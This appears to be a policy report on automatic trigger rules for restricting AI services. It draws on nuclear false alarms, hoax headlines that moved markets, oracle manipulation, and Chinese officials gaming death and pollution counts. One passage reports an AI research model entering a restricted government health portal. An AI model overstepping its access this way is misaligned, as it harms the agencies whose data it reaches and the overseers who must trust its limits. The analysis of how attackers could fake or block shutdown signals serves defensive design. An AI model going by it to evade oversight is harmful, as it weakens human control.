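The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that used silence as one of several conditions for retaliation. Soviet planners feared that an American strike could kill the country's leaders before they could order a response. Perimeter could pass on a launch order by firing special rockets that broadcast it directly to missiles in their silos. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) recounts that in November 1984 a rocket rose from a range near Stalingrad, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites detected the launches, but no one recognized their importance.

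By Podvig's account, a reserve command post could issue the order only if all of these conditions held:

1. The leadership had already given the preliminary command.
2. The post had confirmation of nuclear explosions.
3. The post had established that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, reports that the Perimeter system entered service in 1985 and used seismic, light and pressure data to look for explosions. Other accounts include radiation sensors. Beudot says three duty officers were in the bunker, while the National Security Archive describes "a few military personnel" who could launch the rockets.

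How much those officers could decide is unknown. The best-supported account is that the system was semi-automatic, with people making the last decision, though popular accounts often describe a machine that would have acted alone. Smith, in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, places a computer "at its heart." Podvig, drawing on Soviet documents, reports that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a crisis and told the adversary about, to discourage a strike on the leadership. The idea lacked support at the top, and according to those documents the system never operated that way. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, was still uneasy that so few people would hold the launch order with so much automation around them.

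Two Soviet insiders, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, told the magazine Wired that Perimeter had a different purpose, which was to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces the passage. They said a leader who trusted the system could ignore a doubtful alarm, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack turned out to be real. This is plausible, but both men had reason to present the system in a good light.

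Each added condition made a false positive less likely and a false negative more likely. If a strike had killed the leaders before they gave the preliminary command, Perimeter would apparently have done nothing. One accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow could also have met both the second and third conditions, by shaking the sensors and cutting off the General Staff.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

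The large number of false alarms does not mean that the sensors were bad. Suppose a catastrophe happens on one day in 1,000, and an indicator detects 95 percent of catastrophes but also gives a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days. In 100,000 days there will be 100 catastrophes and 99,900 ordinary days. The indicator will give 95 real alarms and 999 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

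95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

Suppose the rule requires two such indicators to agree, and their errors are independent. Both detect a catastrophe about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and both give a false alarm on one in 10,000 ordinary days (0.01 × 0.01). In 100,000 days that makes about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones, so about 90 percent of alarms are real. But the rule misses about ten catastrophes instead of five.

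American officers applied a rule of this kind on October 3, 1979, when one of three West Coast radars reported, "with high confidence," a missile that would land off Oregon (Odom, 1979, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). The duty officer considered bringing in Defense Secretary Brown and National Security Adviser Brzezinski but decided against it, partly because no second radar confirmed the track. The radar had picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit.

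Shared causes of error, such as a war or earthquake that could set off both a grid signal and a market signal, remove most of the benefit of requiring two indicators to agree. If shared causes account for a tenth of each indicator's false alarms, only about 46 percent of the pair's alarms are real. If they account for all of them, the figure falls to about 8 percent, slightly worse than for one indicator alone. The four command posts in 1979 came close to sharing all their false alarms, while the satellites and radars were much closer to independent.

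One catastrophe every 1,000 days is also far too high a rate for most purposes. If one occurred every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, fewer than 1 percent of a single indicator's alarms would be real, compared with about 47 percent of the pair's alarms.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on what the alarm sets off. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real. Let *A* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *W* the extra harm from waiting when the alarm is real. Waiting has an expected cost of *pW*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Acting is better when

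pW > (1 − p)A, or p > A / (A + W)

Acting on an alarm is justified when the chance that it is false is below W / (A + W), where A is the harm from acting on a false alarm and W is the harm from waiting when the alarm is real. If the two harms are equal, the alarm should be more likely real than false before anyone acts on it. If waiting would do 99 times as much harm as acting wrongly, any chance above 1 percent that the alarm is real is enough.

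Japan's railways are near the extreme where acting on a false alarm does little harm. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, destructive ones. When seismometers on the coast or beside the track detect a dangerous earthquake, the system cuts power to the line and the trains brake automatically. Suppose the destructive waves reach a train 25 seconds after it starts braking, and it slows by 3 kilometers per hour each second. A train that was running at 300 kilometers per hour will have slowed to 225 and will have 44 percent less kinetic energy. In the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011, no bullet train carrying passengers derailed, although an empty test train did.

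Earthquake warnings are sometimes wrong. In August 2013, the Japan Meteorological Agency's public alert system combined a tiny earthquake in Wakayama with noise from a seabed sensor and predicted violent shaking across much of the country. In January 2018, the system mistook two small, distant earthquakes for one large one. Railways briefly stopped trains both times, delaying passengers. If a needless stop costs $100,000 and braking in time would prevent $1 billion of harm (illustrative figures), stopping is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 5,000 is real.

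A nuclear launch is at the other extreme. A mistaken launch could start a nuclear war, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. If a mistaken launch would be a hundred times worse than waiting, launching is justified only when *p* exceeds 99 percent, and even the two independent indicators don't raise it that high. Waiting is also less dangerous than it first appears. Wright pointed out in 2015 that if a surprise attack destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles, submarines could still retaliate with many hundreds of warheads. Soviet planners relied on similar reasoning when they chose to absorb a first strike before answering it. If Perimeter worked as Yarynich and Zheleznyakov described, it made waiting even less dangerous.

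### Where AI restrictions fall

Restrictions on AI lie between a stopped train and a launched missile, roughly in this order:

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | How it can be undone | Reasonable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a train | Passengers arrive late | In minutes | One sensor |
| Alerting staff and loading an older model as a backup | Wasted time and computing power | At once | One indicator |
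| Slowing an AI service for an hour | Delays for customers | At once | One indicator |
| Removing agents' tools | Unfinished tasks | In minutes, plus time to check half-done work | One indicator, for a short period |
| Moving everyone to an older model | Worse answers and some broken products | In minutes or hours | Two independent indicators |
| Stopping inference for everyone | Hospitals and other users lose the service | The service can return, but missed work may not | Two independent indicators, with a person able to cancel |
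| Cutting power to data centers | Other services stop, and the grid may be disturbed | Slowly | Two independent indicators and a person's approval |
| Launching a nuclear missile | Possibly a nuclear war | It can't be | None that is automatic |

The earlier calculation shows roughly when these steps are worthwhile. Suppose that acting in time would prevent $1 billion of harm. With one indicator, there are 95 real alarms for every 999 false ones, so responding is worthwhile if a false alarm costs less than about $95 million. With two independent indicators, the limit rises to about $9 billion. A company could therefore slow its service on the first signal and wait for the second before stopping it. SAC followed the same logic when it started its bombers' engines, which saved time in case the attack was real without committing anyone to further action.

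*W* includes only the harm that the response would prevent, so even a slowdown that causes little disruption has no benefit if the AI system has already done its damage. Braking a train, by contrast, reduces the danger from every earthquake strong enough to derail it.

False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate. With a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each day, a single indicator would interrupt an AI service three or four times a year. Customers could tolerate that if each interruption were a one-hour slowdown, but after several needless shutdowns, operators might learn to override the rule and customers might move to a provider without it. If the rule required two such indicators, independent of each other, to trigger on the same day, false alarms would occur about once every 27 years. That rate is tolerable, but the staff on duty may never have seen the rule fire, so the company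 would need drills.

If *W* is so large that almost any alarm justifies a shutdown, as people who think AI could cause human extinction might argue, then the formula also supports acting without an alarm. In the example, a day on which the single indicator gives no alarm still has about a 0.005 percent chance of being a catastrophe, because the indicator misses one in twenty. A restriction that would prevent $1 billion of harm is therefore worth making permanent if it costs less than about $50,000 a day. A trigger based on that indicator is useful only for restrictions that cost between $50,000 and $95 million each time. If the harm at stake were a million times larger, both limits would be a million times higher, and many shutdowns that now look drastic would cost less than the lower limit and so be worth making permanent.

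## False reports and manipulated prices that set off automated systems

The nuclear false alarms were accidents, but anyone who stands to gain from an automatic response has a reason to trigger it deliberately. False messages have moved the American stock market within minutes, and one trader withdrew more than $100 million from a lending platform by pushing up a price the platform relied on.

### A hacked news account

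At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account that there had been two explosions at the White House and that the president was injured. Over the next three minutes, the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Dow fell about 1 percent, far less than needed to halt trading. Daily Maverick reported that some traders blamed automatic trading for the speed of the fall and the rebound.

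Any program that sold on the message relied on posts under AP's name being genuine. Checking the agency's news wire could have cast doubt on the message, which never appeared there, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* pointed out. The Associated Press (2013) announced the hack at 1:12 p.m., five minutes after the false post. Twitter took about 15 minutes to suspend the account, and by then users had repeated the message some 4,000 times, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Share prices recovered almost at once, but investors who had sold near the bottom did not recover their losses.

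### A false headline about tariffs

On the morning of April 7, 2025, American shares were falling because investors feared President Trump's new tariffs. Posts on X then claimed that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. The S&P 500 rose nearly 6 percent in ten minutes, adding $2.4 trillion, according to The Journal. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traced the claim to one person's apparent misreading of a remark by Hassett, so the false report may have been an honest mistake.

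The claim seemed to gain support as it spread. GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) reports that an X account called Walter Bloomberg repeated it to more than 850,000 followers at about 10:13 a.m. The account has no connection with Bloomberg News. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports that a CNBC anchor read the claim aloud at about 10:15 and said the channel would try to find its source. A colleague wrongly believed that someone had confirmed it, and the claim was on screen by 10:18. Reuters sent it out at 10:20, citing CNBC. According to Euronews (2025), the Walter Bloomberg post had cited Reuters.

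A program that waited for three sources to agree would have found three, all repeating the same unconfirmed claim. Also checking share prices would not have helped, because the rumor itself had raised them. The rise in prices then helped put the rumor on television. CNBC explained that it had been "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time."

The White House denied the report and prices fell back. CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes of showing the claim, and Reuters withdrew its story, according to PolitiFact. Investors who had bought near the peak lost money, but those who held on soon recovered it because Trump announced almost exactly this pause two days later.

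### Mango Markets

Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform, automatically made loans secured by borrowers' holdings, which it valued with a price feed drawn from outside exchanges. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg held contracts on Mango that gained value when the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, rose. He bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the feed, which multiplied its price, and the platform let him withdraw about $110 million against his apparent gains.

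The feed reported the exchanges' prices correctly. Mango wrongly assumed that a lender could sell a large holding of a thinly traded token at its latest price. The price collapsed within about an hour, once the buying stopped, but the money was already gone. Eisenberg returned about $67 million after a vote by the token's holders and kept the rest.

A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, in what the Justice Department called its first case over manipulation of an open cryptocurrency market. Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions in May 2025. Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025) explain in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* that the judge threw out the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them. Prosecutors had pointed to staff in Manhattan who helped detect the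 manipulation and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried to withdraw tokens. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), the judge found that neither was an essential part of the crimes.

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, partly because the evidence did not show that he had made false representations to Mango, a platform run by software. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that prosecutors had to decide whether to bring the other two charges again.

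The ruling did not make this kind of trading lawful. Eisenberg had argued that the platform's code permitted what he did. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court did not find this relevant to his purchases on other exchanges, which the court judged by their effect on the wider market. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, had also brought a civil suit in which it could seek fines, repayment and a trading ban, according to Blockworks. The dispute has since moved to Wyoming, where Law360's *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al* (2026) lists a contract suit against the company behind the platform.

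A law that ties AI restrictions to an indicator should explicitly ban manipulating that indicator. A general fraud law may require a false statement, and someone who moves a real price may not have made one.

### Bets on a thermometer and a map

Prediction markets, where people bet on real events, settle each bet using a source named in advance. Polymarket, one of the largest, used a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport for bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On the evening of April 15, 2026, the station's reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A similar jump occurred on April 6. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, with each day's total more than double the usual amount. One trader bet $119 on April 15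 and made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

No other station in the area recorded the jump. The French weather service inspected the equipment and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering. The police were still investigating in late April. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather company, had spotted the anomaly quickly because his firm certifies insurance policies at the airport that pay out based on measured weather conditions. Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, four days after the second jump.

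In November 2025, a change to a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, settled a Polymarket bet on whether Russia would take the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Users had put $1.3 million into the market, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The terms of a similar market, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, counted the town as captured if any part of one intersection was shaded red, even if Russia later lost it.

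Shortly before the deadline, someone at the institute marked the intersection as Russian. Polymarket paid the winners, some of whom earned returns of up to 33,000 percent, and the shading was gone by morning. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) called the edit unauthorized. The institute reportedly dismissed a staff member, but it is unclear whether the person who made the edit had bet on the outcome.

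### Report, measurement and world

The AP hackers and the map editor each faked a report. Nothing had happened at the White House or in Myrnohrad, and no instrument had recorded anything. Bettors can also try to get a false report by pressuring its author. An Israeli journalist has said that Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes.

If the suspicions in Paris are right, someone there faked a temperature reading. The thermometer may have accurately measured the air around it, but the rest of the city was no warmer.

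Eisenberg really did raise the price he needed, and other people could cause the events they have bet on. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reports experts' warnings that such bets could lead to disaster. A person who has bet on a fire can light one. In July 2026 the CFTC settled a case against former congressman George Santos, who had bet on his own attendance at that year's State of the Union address. *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (Foley & Lardner, 2026) reports the CFTC's claim that he moved the odds with misleading posts about his plans. He could also have decided the bet by attending or staying at home. He did not admit wrongdoing.

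An AI rule could be set off in the same ways, by a false death count, a doctored meter or a blackout that someone caused in order to trigger it. Checking the data would not expose the deliberate blackout, because the readings would be accurate. But such a blackout would be very difficult to arrange on a large grid, where lowering the frequency by half a hertz could require losing 16,000 megawatts of generation.

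A market index's size gives it much less protection against false reports. Buying enough shares to lift the S&P 500 by 6 percent would be extremely expensive, but one false sentence lifted it that much at no cost, because share prices depend on what investors believe.

### When an attack pays

Let *G* be what an attacker gains from the response, *C* the cost of moving enough sources to set it off or block it, *q* the chance of being caught and *F* the penalty. An attack pays when

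G > C + qF

Santos made about $17,500. He settled by giving up that profit and paying a fine of the same size, so *F* was $35,000. If his posts cost nothing, and leaving aside legal fees and his three-year trading ban, the scheme would have been profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught was below one half.

If a rule fires when at least *k* of *n* sources pass a threshold, an attacker must manipulate *k* sources to set it off falsely, or *n* − *k* + 1 to block it in a real emergency. If all five of five sources must agree, a false trigger takes five sources, but blocking the rule takes only one. If three of five are enough, either attack takes three. Sources that copy one another count as one source, as the tariff headline showed.

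The size of the automatic response also affects whether an attack is profitable. As an illustration, suppose a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, has bet $500 million against an AI company. A restriction lasting several weeks would lower the share price by 4 percent, so the attacker's gain, *G*, would be $20 million. Manipulating three sources at $2 million each would cost $6 million, and a 20 percent chance of a $50 million penalty would add $10 million in expected cost, leaving a profit of $4 million. Requiring five sources would raise the total cost to $20 million, so the attacker would only break even. If the restriction instead lasted an hour and lowered the price by 0.4 percent, the gain would be $2 million, and the attack would lose money even if it required manipulating only one source.

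### Who might attack an AI rule

A company could have a motive to fake a signal that restricted only a rival's AI service, because some of the rival's customers would switch to its own. Applying the rule to every company would remove that motive, but it would also make the rule more useful to a hostile state. The state could deprive hospitals and cybersecurity teams of AI with a single false signal, perhaps just before attacking them in another way.

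Fines do little to deter a foreign government, so *qF* is close to zero for such an attacker and the defense has to come from *C*. An extortionist might not need to move any source. If a day's outage would cost a company $50 million, the company might pay a few million to someone who had convincingly shown that they could cause one.

Some of the same people would at other times want to prevent a restriction. A state using a commercial AI service to break into foreign networks would want the indicators to look normal until it had finished. An investor who owned shares in the AI company would want the service to keep running. The false tariff headline raised share prices, so if a rule restricted AI until a share index recovered, a similar headline could end the restriction early.

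### Defenses and the time they take

The table estimates whether four defenses would have stopped each false signal. The times in the headings are rough.

| Case | Signed data (under a second) | Independent measurement (seconds to minutes) | Ten-minute delay | Human confirmation (minutes to hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP account | Yes, if the hackers lacked the key | No instrument, but AP's wire was a second source | Yes | Yes, with a call to the White House |
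| Tariff headline | No | None exists for a president's plans | No | It failed at CNBC |
| Mango Markets | No | No, the price was real | Makes the attack dearer | Probably |
| Paris thermometer | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Ukraine map | No, an insider made the edit | Probably, from other maps or satellite images | No | Yes, if a second person reviews edits |

A digital signature lets a receiver check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody altered it on the way. This takes almost no time, so a trigger rule should require a signature. But a signature doesn't show that the data is accurate. If someone heats a thermometer, its wrong reading will still carry a valid signature.

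Independent physical measurements are the best protection against tampering at one site. Polymarket's move to Le Bourget only replaced one thermometer with another, whereas a false reading from one station would have little effect on the median of five. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi, a rival prediction market, arranged in August 2026 to verify some weather bets with data from The Weather Company. This adds an outside check, but also another company whose computers and staff an attacker could target. Many separate meters can measure grid frequency, so checking it does not depend on any one company.

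A delay works if the false signal ends, or someone exposes it, before the delay is over. Ten minutes would have been enough for the AP message, because the agency announced the hack after five. The tariff claim would have needed about half an hour, and the map a whole night. Averaging also reduces the effect of a brief false signal. *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (Carter, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Polymarket began to settle bets on seven cryptocurrencies with a time-weighted average, which counts each moment in a period equally. If someone pushes a price to ten times its normal level for five minutes, the hourly average rises by only 75 percent, and the hourly median does not move. But a real jump would also take more than half an hour to change the median, which is far too slow if the indicator is grid frequency.

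Human confirmation can catch signals that are technically valid but implausible, such as a five-degree rise on a cooling evening. Hallali could do this because he knew the station and had other data to compare. The CNBC employee apparently relied only on a mistaken belief that someone else had checked. Confirmation also takes longest at night and on holidays, when an attacker would probably act.

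The Institute for the Study of War now combines delay with review by posting one note on its map while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final. A rule for reducing AI capability could likewise exclude provisional death counts, but the reduction would then have to wait for the final ones.

For faster indicators, a company could slow its service as soon as several signed readings agreed, and give staff 30 minutes to examine the readings before shutting the service down. The rule would have to specify what happens if nobody answers. If the shutdown then goes ahead, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its own alerts, an attacker can cause one by sending a false signal and keeping the staff from responding. Cancelling the shutdown when nobody answers would instead let an attacker prevent one just by keeping the staff from responding.

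## When officials manage the numbers they are judged by

The people with the strongest reason to distort an indicator are often the ones who report it. They can keep the figure on the preferred side of its threshold by changing what they count, when they report it or how they behave, without hacking an account or cornering a market. This report calls that indicator management. China's limits on accidental deaths, which worked like a trigger rule for officials' careers, show that it can happen even when the indicator is a count of deaths.

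### China's death ceilings

In 2004 the Chinese government began giving each province "death ceilings," with a separate limit for each category of accidental death. Provincial leaders who exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance at promotion. Until then promotion had depended largely on economic growth, and Chinese workers were more than ten times as likely to die on the job as American or British ones. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), the economist Raymond Fisman explained that a province might be allowed 1,300 workplace deaths with no consequences, but at 1,301 its leader would probably not advance.

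Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, or roughly 8 percent a year, and provinces generally met their targets. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the reported deaths with the ceilings. Many provinces finished the year exactly at the ceiling or just below it, and very few finished just above. The same sharp drop at the ceiling appeared in every category of accident.

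Better safety alone would not produce such a break, because officials can't control accidents that precisely. Suppose a province with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths a year improves its mines and roads until it can expect exactly that number. If the deaths are independent of one another, chance typically moves the annual total by about 36, and the province exceeds its ceiling about half the time. To be 95 percent sure of staying within the ceiling, it would have to lower the expected number to about 1,242. Honestly reported totals would vary by dozens from year to year, and a total of 1,300 would be about as likely as 1,301.

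The timing was also suspicious, because the break appeared only in the year-end totals and not in the figures for the first three quarters. A province near its ceiling could have closed its mines in December and really saved lives, but that would rarely have brought its total exactly to the limit. In the AEA interview, Fisman suggests that officials found some way to adjust the numbers other than leaving deaths unreported, and mentions reports that Chicago police had reclassified homicides as natural deaths.

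The program probably made work safer too. Deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, which Fisman and Wang interpret as incentives at different levels of government reinforcing one another. This evidence is indirect because municipal officials with targets of their own also had a reason to misreport, and how much of the 45 percent fall was real remains unknown.

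### Blue-sky days

The central government also judged city officials by their number of "blue-sky days," on which an air pollution index stayed below 100. In *'Effortless Perfection'*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) tested confidential daily data for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010 for a break at the cut-off. About half the cities had a break in their readings of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across. Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide readings had no break, but those gases seldom determined whether a day qualified.

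Suspicious readings were more common on clear days with little wind. Pollution doesn't blow away on such days, and good visibility makes a falsely low figure hard to notice. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because they had no independent measurements for most cities. They also distinguish false reporting from temporary driving bans and factory closures. Those measures reduce pollution, and could make readings cluster below the cut-off without creating a sharp break.

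Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automatic monitors earned up to 20 points for air quality. If *p* was its share of blue-sky days, its score between the minimum and the maximum was

20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

One more blue-sky day was therefore worth about 0.1 points. The yearly score rose gradually, but each day still either passed or failed. A city gained as much by slightly lowering a reading that was barely over the cut-off as by bringing its dirtiest day under it, and it gained nothing from an improvement that left a day above the cut-off.

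### What automatic reporting fixed

Local environmental bureaus used to collect the data from monitoring stations and could leave out bad hours or report a lower number. Starting in 2012, the government connected the stations to a network that sent their readings to Beijing in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the change.

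Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35 percent of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements did not jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier, and the stations measured PM10 with the same equipment and method as before. Reported levels stayed higher in the following months, and readings no longer clustered at the cut-offs. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled, although publicity about pollution also increased and may explain some of the rise.

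Greenstone and colleagues found clear signs of underreporting in 33 of the 74 cities they examined individually. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more. A test for a break at the cut-off could have missed much of this, because a city that lowers all its readings by a third leaves no gap at any particular number.

### What it did not cure

Automation made recorded readings harder to alter, but officials could still interfere with the instruments. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) describes the arrest of five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into air-quality detectors. Two months later, China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with such equipment a crime. Caixin Global's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reports that inspectors caught officials in another city using "mist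 cannons" to spray water near a monitor.

In 2016 the environment ministry took the pollution monitoring stations away from local governments and hired six private firms to run them. The ministry paid the firms itself so that they wouldn't depend on the cities. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2025) found that cities gave the firms other work. After the reform, the chance that a city would sign a contract in a given quarter with the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, compared with an earlier rate of 12.5 percent. After a city signed a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, but satellite measurements did not change significantly. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

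Accurate readings can also give a false picture. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used satellite data to compare air near the monitors with air elsewhere. After automation, pollution within 3 kilometers of a monitor fell by 3.2 percent relative to unmonitored areas, but the effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. Official documents from 72 cities openly listed measures aimed at the monitors' surroundings, such as traffic restrictions and dust control. According to VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain*, some factories release untreated waste during heavy rain, which dilutes it below the level that sets off a water-quality alarm.

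### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two laws describe this behavior. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control people or events. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a number matters to decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved delayed recording complaints until they had solved them.

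The air quality data fit Goodhart's law closely. Greenstone and colleagues found that PM10 readings tracked satellite measurements better after automation took some control of the figures away from local officials.

Campbell's law also predicts damage to the work that the numbers are meant to measure. Fisman and colleagues found that after a city signed a contract with its monitoring firm, it took fewer enforcement actions against air polluters within 15 kilometers of a monitor. Officials had already secured better readings, so they had less need to confront local factories.

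A measure can also fail without any dishonesty. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that choosing the best scores always selects some lucky errors too. If a government rewarded the ten cities with the lowest pollution readings, some would have ordinary air and a favorable measurement error. The paper treats Campbell's law as the case where someone with different goals knows which measure the regulator will use and acts on that knowledge. An AI developer facing a published threshold would be in that position.

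### An AI developer close to the threshold

If Congress made the harm thresholds in H.R. 9917 automatic, a company would lose the use of its AI service after the service caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have several ways to stay below those thresholds.

A company could report an incident late. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model entered a restricted government health statistics portal on June 18 and that OpenAI told the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days later. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual records. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long. OpenAI was not facing an automatic cutoff, and a company that was would have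 more reason to wait, especially if it could fix the fault first and then argue that a cutoff no longer served any purpose.

The AI company could dispute the cause. If twelve people had died in the waterworks outbreak, it would need to cast doubt on only three. It might blame the sensor, or argue that some of the victims were already dying of something else. Damage estimates leave even more room for argument. An airline grounded by faulty software loses ticket sales, but some passengers travel later, and the AI company's economists could choose assumptions that brought the total to $95 million.

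A company could settle quietly by paying a family or a hospital without admitting that its system was at fault, and asking for silence in return. The Homeland Security Secretary could subpoena the records but would first have to suspect something. Under the draft posted by the U.S. House of Representatives, freedom-of-information laws would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit, so journalists would have trouble checking the official tally against cases they had found.

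The company could split one incident into several, since the draft doesn't say whether the ten deaths must come from one event. If four people died in each of three towns, the company could report three incidents of four deaths each, or separate the deaths by customer or software version. A rule that added up all deaths from the same fault over a year would make this harder, though the company could still argue that the faults were different.

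The company could also make its service safer, which is what the rule is for. But it would gain most by preventing the deaths that investigators could most easily trace to it, much as Chinese cities cleaned the air around their monitors. It might stop selling to hospitals, where patients often die and families look for a cause. If its system had been saving more patients than it harmed, total deaths would rise while the count of deaths caused by AI fell.

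### How the size of the penalty changes each incentive

Let *L* be what the restriction would cost the company, *r* the amount by which some action reduces the chance of a restriction, and *c* the cost of that action. The action pays if

rL > c

Suppose the service earns $20 million a day. A slowdown that loses 2 percent of revenue for 30 days costs $12 million, a five-day shutdown costs $100 million and a 30-day shutdown costs $600 million. The last three columns of the table give the company's net gain from each action, in millions of dollars. The costs and probabilities are illustrative, except for the fine for late reporting, which is the draft's maximum of $2 million a day. The cost of late reporting assumes a 60-day delay and a 30 percent chance of being caught.

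| Action | Cost | Cut in the chance of a restriction | Slowdown | Five-day shutdown | 30-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 60 days late | $36 million | 50 points | −30 | +14 | +264 |
| Dispute the cause | $5 million | 40 points | −0.2 | +35 | +235 |
| Pay for silence | $10 million | 50 points | −4 | +40 | +290 |
| Split the incident | $3 million | 20 points | −0.6 | +17 | +117 |
| Fund a safety program | $20 million | 6 points | −19 | −14 | +16 |

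With the slowdown, none of the actions is worth its cost. With the five-day shutdown, all four kinds of indicator management are worth their cost, but the safety program is not. The 30-day shutdown makes the safety program worthwhile too, but paying for silence is about 18 times as profitable.

Safety spending does badly in the table because the company has to pay for it in advance, when it would probably never have reached the threshold anyway. The company can wait until the ninth or tenth death before paying for silence. The table leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which give companies a reason to invest in safety regardless of the rule. A company that already had nine deaths on its record would also gain much more from an urgent repair than from a general safety program. A $20 million repair that cut the chance of a tenth death by 50 percentage points would be worthwhile under either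 shutdown.

### Remedies

Outside measurement worked for air pollution because an instrument can measure particles without knowing where they came from, but no instrument can show that an AI system caused a death. The nearest equivalent would be to copy the system's operating records to a public agency as the system produces them, so that the company couldn't choose what to send. Hospitals, coroners and insurers could also report suspected cases to the agency as a check on the company's reports, much as satellites provided a check on the monitoring stations. These measures would make deliberate undercounting harder but wouldn't eliminate honest undercounting.

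The organization that keeps the tally should be banned from selling other services to AI companies. China had no such ban, and Fisman and colleagues speculate that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the monitors. A ban could also deter the people best able to investigate a model, since they may want to work for its developer.

Replacing H.R. 9917's single threshold of ten deaths with graduated steps would reduce the reward for hiding the tenth death. If the $600 million cost of the 30-day shutdown were spread evenly over 60 deaths, at $10 million each, none of the four kinds of indicator management in the table would be worth its cost for a single death. The company would also have a reason to prevent the eleventh death, which a single threshold would not give it. But the first ten deaths would cost it only $100 million in total, a weak response to a system that was killing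 people. Spreading the cost over 20 deaths would be stricter, but at $30 million each, paying for silence would become profitable again, and for every death instead of only the tenth.

As with outside attackers, the penalty *F* for concealment has to take account of the chance *q* of being caught. Paying for silence gains the company $290 million under the 30-day shutdown. Concealment stops paying when

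F > (rL − c) / q

If a company has a 30 percent chance of being caught hiding a death, the penalty must exceed about $967 million to deter it. A $700 million fine would be larger than the cost of the shutdown but still too small. At the draft's rate of $2 million a day, the company would have to hide the death for about 16 months before the fine reached $967 million.

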